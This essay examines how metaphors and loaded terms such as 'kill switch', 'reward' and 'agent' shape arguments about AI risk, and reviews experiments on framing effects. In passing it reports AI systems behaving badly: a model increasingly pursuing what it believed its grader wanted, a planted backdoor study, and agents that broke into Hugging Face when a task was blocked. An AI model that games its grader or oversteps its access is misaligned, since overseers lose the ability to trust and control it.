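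The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) handles its metaphor more carefully. An emergency stop on a factory machine cuts the power to one device in one place, while an AI model may run as thousands of copies in several countries. The bill's short title uses the phrase "kill switch", but its opening describes its purpose as requiring companies to maintain a "technical capability" for shutting down certain technology. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so.

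An inspector could test that capability by ordering a drill and timing how long the developer takes to stop every copy it runs, though the drill would not cover stolen copies.

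## Whether metaphors change conclusions, and whether arguments can do without them

A misleading metaphor does harm only if it changes what somebody concludes. A legislator could hear someone compare AI to uranium, find the comparison vivid and still vote the same way. Psychologists have tested whether metaphors shift readers' opinions, mostly on subjects other than AI, and disagree about the results. People who write about AI risk also disagree about whether they could give up metaphors without losing anything.

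### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then wrote what Addison should do. In the beast group, 74 per cent mainly wanted enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 per cent in the virus group. The rest mainly wanted to find the causes of crime or to reform things like schools and the economy.

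In a separate survey, people who imagined a wild beast loose in a city all wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, while those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. The students apparently carried these remedies over to crime, as Gentner's theory of analogy predicts.

In later experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that a single word, "beast" or "virus", was enough to produce the effect if it described crime in the first sentence of the report. But when people only thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word, the two groups answered alike.

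The position of the metaphor also mattered. When it opened the report, 40 per cent of the beast group chose to look further into the police or prisons, compared with 22 per cent of the virus group. When it came in the last sentence, the figures were 31 and 36 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests a metaphor works by influencing how people interpret what they read next.

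### A control group and a disputed policy

Comparing "beast" with "virus" doesn't show how either differs from plain language, so Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a version that called crime a "problem". They also tested versions without phrases that might extend the metaphor, such as "in good shape". They found no effect of the wording in any of their four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. The first three were too small to detect a small effect reliably, but the fourth had 1,026 participants.

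Two of these experiments recorded people's views before and after reading, and people moved towards enforcement whichever version they read. In the American one, the average number of enforcement policies among a reader's top two rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Reading about rising crime had a much larger effect than the choice of words.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the policy options, neighbourhood watch schemes, more as social reform than as enforcement. On a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, its average rating was 59 in an earlier survey and 37 in 2014. After reclassifying it as reform, they found that "beast" readers were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose enforcement, both in the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues and in a new one of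 their own. With the old classification, the combined data pointed the other way. The new classification is more sensible, but the result is not strong evidence because it reverses when one answer changes category.

To avoid this problem, Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran another experiment with only two options, more street patrols or better education. The beast group chose patrols 61 per cent of the time and the virus group 53 per cent. The researchers tested whether the share of all choices that matched the metaphor differed from half, and found about a 4 per cent probability of a result like this by chance. If the groups were of similar size, comparing them directly gives a probability of about 8 per cent, so the finding is borderline.

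| Experiment | Participants | "Beast" readers favouring enforcement | "Virus" readers favouring enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| The same, one metaphorical word | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| The same, word presented before the report only | 235 | 64% | 65% |
| Steen and colleagues, largest experiment, first choice of five policies | 1,026 | 53% | 55% |
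| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

In the fourth row, the participants include a third group, who read that crime was a "problem". Of these, 56 per cent favoured enforcement.

The 2011 paper described the metaphor's effect as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. In the 2015 two-option experiment, however, 71 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats chose patrols. That 22-point gap was nearly three times as large as the gap between the metaphors.

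Thibodeau and Boroditsky also object that "problem" is not a neutral control. When readers rated how severe each word made crime seem, "problem" scored 58 out of 100, against 80 for "beast" and 78 for "virus". Readers also found "problem" a much more ordinary way to talk about crime. Replacing either metaphor with "problem" therefore changes several things at once, so the "problem" group doesn't show what people would think without any framing. But this objection doesn't explain why the beast and virus groups in the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues answered so similarly, because that comparison doesn't involve the control. Also, someone editing a policy paper faces the same choice between a metaphor and a plain word, and would want to know the whole effect of the swap.

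Being aware of a metaphor may not protect a reader from its influence, although people often say that such metaphors work without readers noticing them. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked the students in their first experiment to underline the most influential part of the report, only 3 per cent chose the metaphor, and most chose the crime figures. This doesn't show that the students missed the metaphor, because people can notice a word without thinking that it influenced them. In the later experiments, about 65 per cent of readers could remember the metaphor or a close synonym, but remembering it made no detectable difference to how far they followed it.

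### Experiments on AI

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested human rather than physical comparisons, analysing answers from 815 people in the United States. Most of them read seven or eight pages about either language models or the recommendation systems that choose what people see online. Half of these texts used words for human behaviour, for example that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half had the same content but referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them".

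Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of it and whether it could match doctors and teachers. Hou and colleagues compared how much the two groups' answers had changed using Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Across both technologies, the data favoured the hypothesis that the human wording made no difference on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other.

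Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a claim that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. They came to see AI's effect on society as less positive, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change. They also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, though part of that drop might be because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after. It was unclear whether these readers became more afraid of losing control of AI. The articles differed from the other texts in their whole message, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the nuclear comparison.

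The same difficulty affects *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, which describes an experiment in a nationally representative survey. People who read a text that framed AI as social progress supported it more than those who read one that framed it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing film robots or friendly assistants had an effect only in combination with the texts. Readers of the Pandora's box text may have been responding to the Greek myth's image of released evils that nobody can put back, or just to the message that AI is dangerous.

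These studies tested members of the public, not specialists, and seldom used a metaphor from physics or engineering. None of them compared "containment", "takeoff" or "explosion" with a plain description. We therefore don't know whether such words change anyone's conclusions about AI risk.

The results for anthropomorphic wording may not carry over to physical metaphors. The word "beast" suggests a definite remedy that a reader can apply to crime, and "containment" and "brakes" also suggest remedies. Saying that a model "thinks" suggests no particular answer to most of the questions Hou and colleagues asked. People have also heard for years that computers think, so a few more pages of such wording may have little effect.

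Specialists know more than the public and might reject a bad inference more easily, but nobody knows much about future AI systems, so even specialists have little to check the inference against. If the effect is small, an experiment on specialists would be difficult, because researchers would need to recruit about 660 of them for each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference like the one between 61 and 53 per cent.

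### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI, argues that people should largely stop relying on analogies when they discuss AI risk. He says speakers tend to pick an analogy for the image it creates, and audiences then mistake it for a model of how AI works, even when the speaker never claimed it was one.

One of Barnett's examples comes from Ajeya Cotra, who relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or baby chimpanzee that is charming when small but may maul you when it grows up. Barnett asks why the animal is not a golden retriever, which also grows up among people and usually stays gentle. The chimpanzee is a fair example of how a kind upbringing can fail, but anyone who uses it to argue that training is likely to fail has to explain why AI resembles the chimpanzee more than the dog.

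Looking for a rival comparison is a quick and useful check. Maas collected so many analogies for AI that a writer can probably find one for almost any conclusion. The rival may also show what the dispute depends on. People bred dogs, but not chimpanzees, over many generations for how they behave towards humans. Which animal is the better comparison therefore depends on how deeply training changes a model's dispositions. Researchers can study this without mentioning animals, as Hubinger and colleagues did with their planted backdoor.

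*Analogy bank for AI safety* accepts Barnett's warning but describes how an argument by analogy can work. In its example, governments should regulate AI because they regulate cigarettes, and AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good. This works only if AI and cigarettes are similar in the respects that justify regulation. A critic can ask what those are, and the answer might be that cigarettes harm bystanders who never agreed to the risk. The argument then becomes that governments should regulate products that seriously harm bystanders, and that AI is one of them. This argument doesn't depend on the comparison with cigarettes, though the comparison may have helped someone think of it.

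Barnett wants writers to replace analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself. He also offers a picture of the future for comparison, which he stresses is not an argument. In it, companies train AI systems on human data to fill roles humans now hold, people inspect and select the systems, and progress is gradual. He calls this a fairly straightforward extrapolation of 2024 trends.

One reader replied that this was no improvement. The systems don't exist yet, so nobody can appeal to how they work, and Barnett had offered neither a detailed model nor specific predictions. The reader added that even "straightforward" is a metaphor, since it suggests that continuing in a straight line is simpler or more natural than speeding up or changing course. An openly stated analogy at least lets everyone see what the argument is based on.

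A "straightforward" extrapolation does involve an unstated choice about which pattern to continue. Suppose a measure of AI progress has gone from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 in successive years. If it keeps rising by 4 a year, as it did in the last year, it will reach 48 after ten more years, but if it keeps doubling, it will reach 8,192. Both forecasts extend a straight line, but the second line is straight only on a logarithmic scale.

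This is a good objection to Barnett's picture but a weaker one to his advice. A forecaster who says that the measure will keep doubling has named a quantity and a rule for its growth, and another year or two of data could show that the forecast is wrong. Models of takeoff such as Davidson's make many doubtful assumptions, but a critic can find an assumption and change it, which nobody can do with a comparison to chimpanzees. The reader is right that people will still need comparisons to decide which models to build, particularly for systems unlike any that exist today.

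### Names that hide a missing argument

A single technical term can have the same effect as an analogy, and AI researchers have worried about this for half a century. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". A programmer who calls a routine "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands something, and may mislead others. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it had to do with understanding. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, he called such names "wishful mnemonics".

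In *Dreams of AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner applies this criticism to people who study AI risk. Turner lists many terms that could distort their thinking, including "agent", "power-seeking", "optimisation pressure" and "reward". In reinforcement learning, a reward is just the score an attempt receives, but in everyday speech it is something a person wants. People can therefore easily infer from "training increases reward" that "the trained model wants reward".

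McDermott's test replaces "reward" with a meaningless label: "Training reinforces actions that receive a high G0034, so the model will want a high G0034." Put this way, the argument plainly needs another step, because a process can favour a behaviour without giving the system a desire for whatever the process measures. That step may still be true, but evidence for it has to come from studying the model, not from the word "reward". Højmark and colleagues looked for such evidence and found that, over one training run, a model increasingly did what it believed its grader wanted.

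Several people who replied to Turner agreed that the terms are suggestive, but thought that experienced researchers learn to detach them from their everyday senses. One pointed out that "expectation" in mathematics means an average weighted by probability, and that using the word doesn't imply that a program looks forward to something. On this view, critics should object only when someone draws a bad inference from a term. Another respondent distinguished between showing that people use loose terms and showing that the case for AI risk depends on them. He or she thought that one well-known argument for such risk would survive if a neutral phrase replaced "reward" throughout, but Turner disagreed.

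Specialists in other fields can detach a word from its ordinary meaning. Physicists say that quarks have "colour", and none of them expects a red quark to look red. But physicists have equations that settle what follows from a quark's colour, so they don't need the everyday sense. Statisticians likewise have a mathematical definition of "expectation". "Agent" and "power-seeking" have no comparable definition that everyone uses, so a specialist who tries to ignore the everyday sense may have little else to reason with.

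Replacing every suggestive term creates its own problems. Long substitutes are hard to keep in mind during an argument. They can also give a false impression of precision, as when someone defines an agent as anything trained by reinforcement learning, although that isn't what people were trying to understand. One person who replied suggested asking for a typical example instead. If someone says that strong optimisation leads to a takeover, a listener can ask for one system that would do this, apply the argument to it, and see where the argument fails. This keeps the familiar word, but the conclusion has to follow from the example.

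### Terms with two audiences

A term may also have a precise technical definition and a much grander everyday meaning. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that AI companies and researchers benefit from this, because the everyday meaning attracts money and attention, and if someone objects, the speaker can claim to have meant the technical one. They call the practice "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslighting".

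The first row of the following table is Turner's example, and the others are among those that LaCroix and colleagues discuss.

| Term | Technical meaning | Familiar meaning | Conclusion that needs its own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | A number that guides training | Something one wants | The model wants a high score |
| Agent | A program that repeatedly chooses actions and receives the results | Someone who acts on intentions and can bear blame | The system is responsible for the harm, and its developer is not |
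| Alignment | Often, success at matching recorded human preferences | Harmony with human values | We can safely give the system power |
| Hallucination | A false output that reads like a fact | Perceiving something that isn't there | The model perceives things |

LaCroix and colleagues don't claim that every speaker intends to deceive. A researcher may sincerely mean the narrow definition while a funder hears the broad one, and the incentive to keep the term remains. This makes the charge more plausible but harder to test. They argue that such terms affect investment, press coverage and policy, and illustrate this with headlines and company statements rather than measurements. Hou and colleagues' results count against a quick, direct effect on public opinion, but not against a slow effect from years of repetition or an effect on investors.

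Most of these examples are anthropomorphic, but physical terms can follow the same pattern. Someone may use "intelligence explosion" in Tadepalli's sense, for a rising growth rate, and let an audience imagine something instantaneous. If a critic objects that progress takes months, the speaker can reply that the term only meant a rising growth rate. To avoid this, a writer can define the term where it appears and draw only the conclusions that follow from the definition.

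The most modest description of a system is not always the safest. LaCroix and colleagues describe an "agentic" system as a loop that generates text, calls other software, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. That description is broadly accurate for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, but it sounds harmless. Someone deciding whether to connect such a system to the internet would learn more from a record of what it had done when a task was blocked than from this description.
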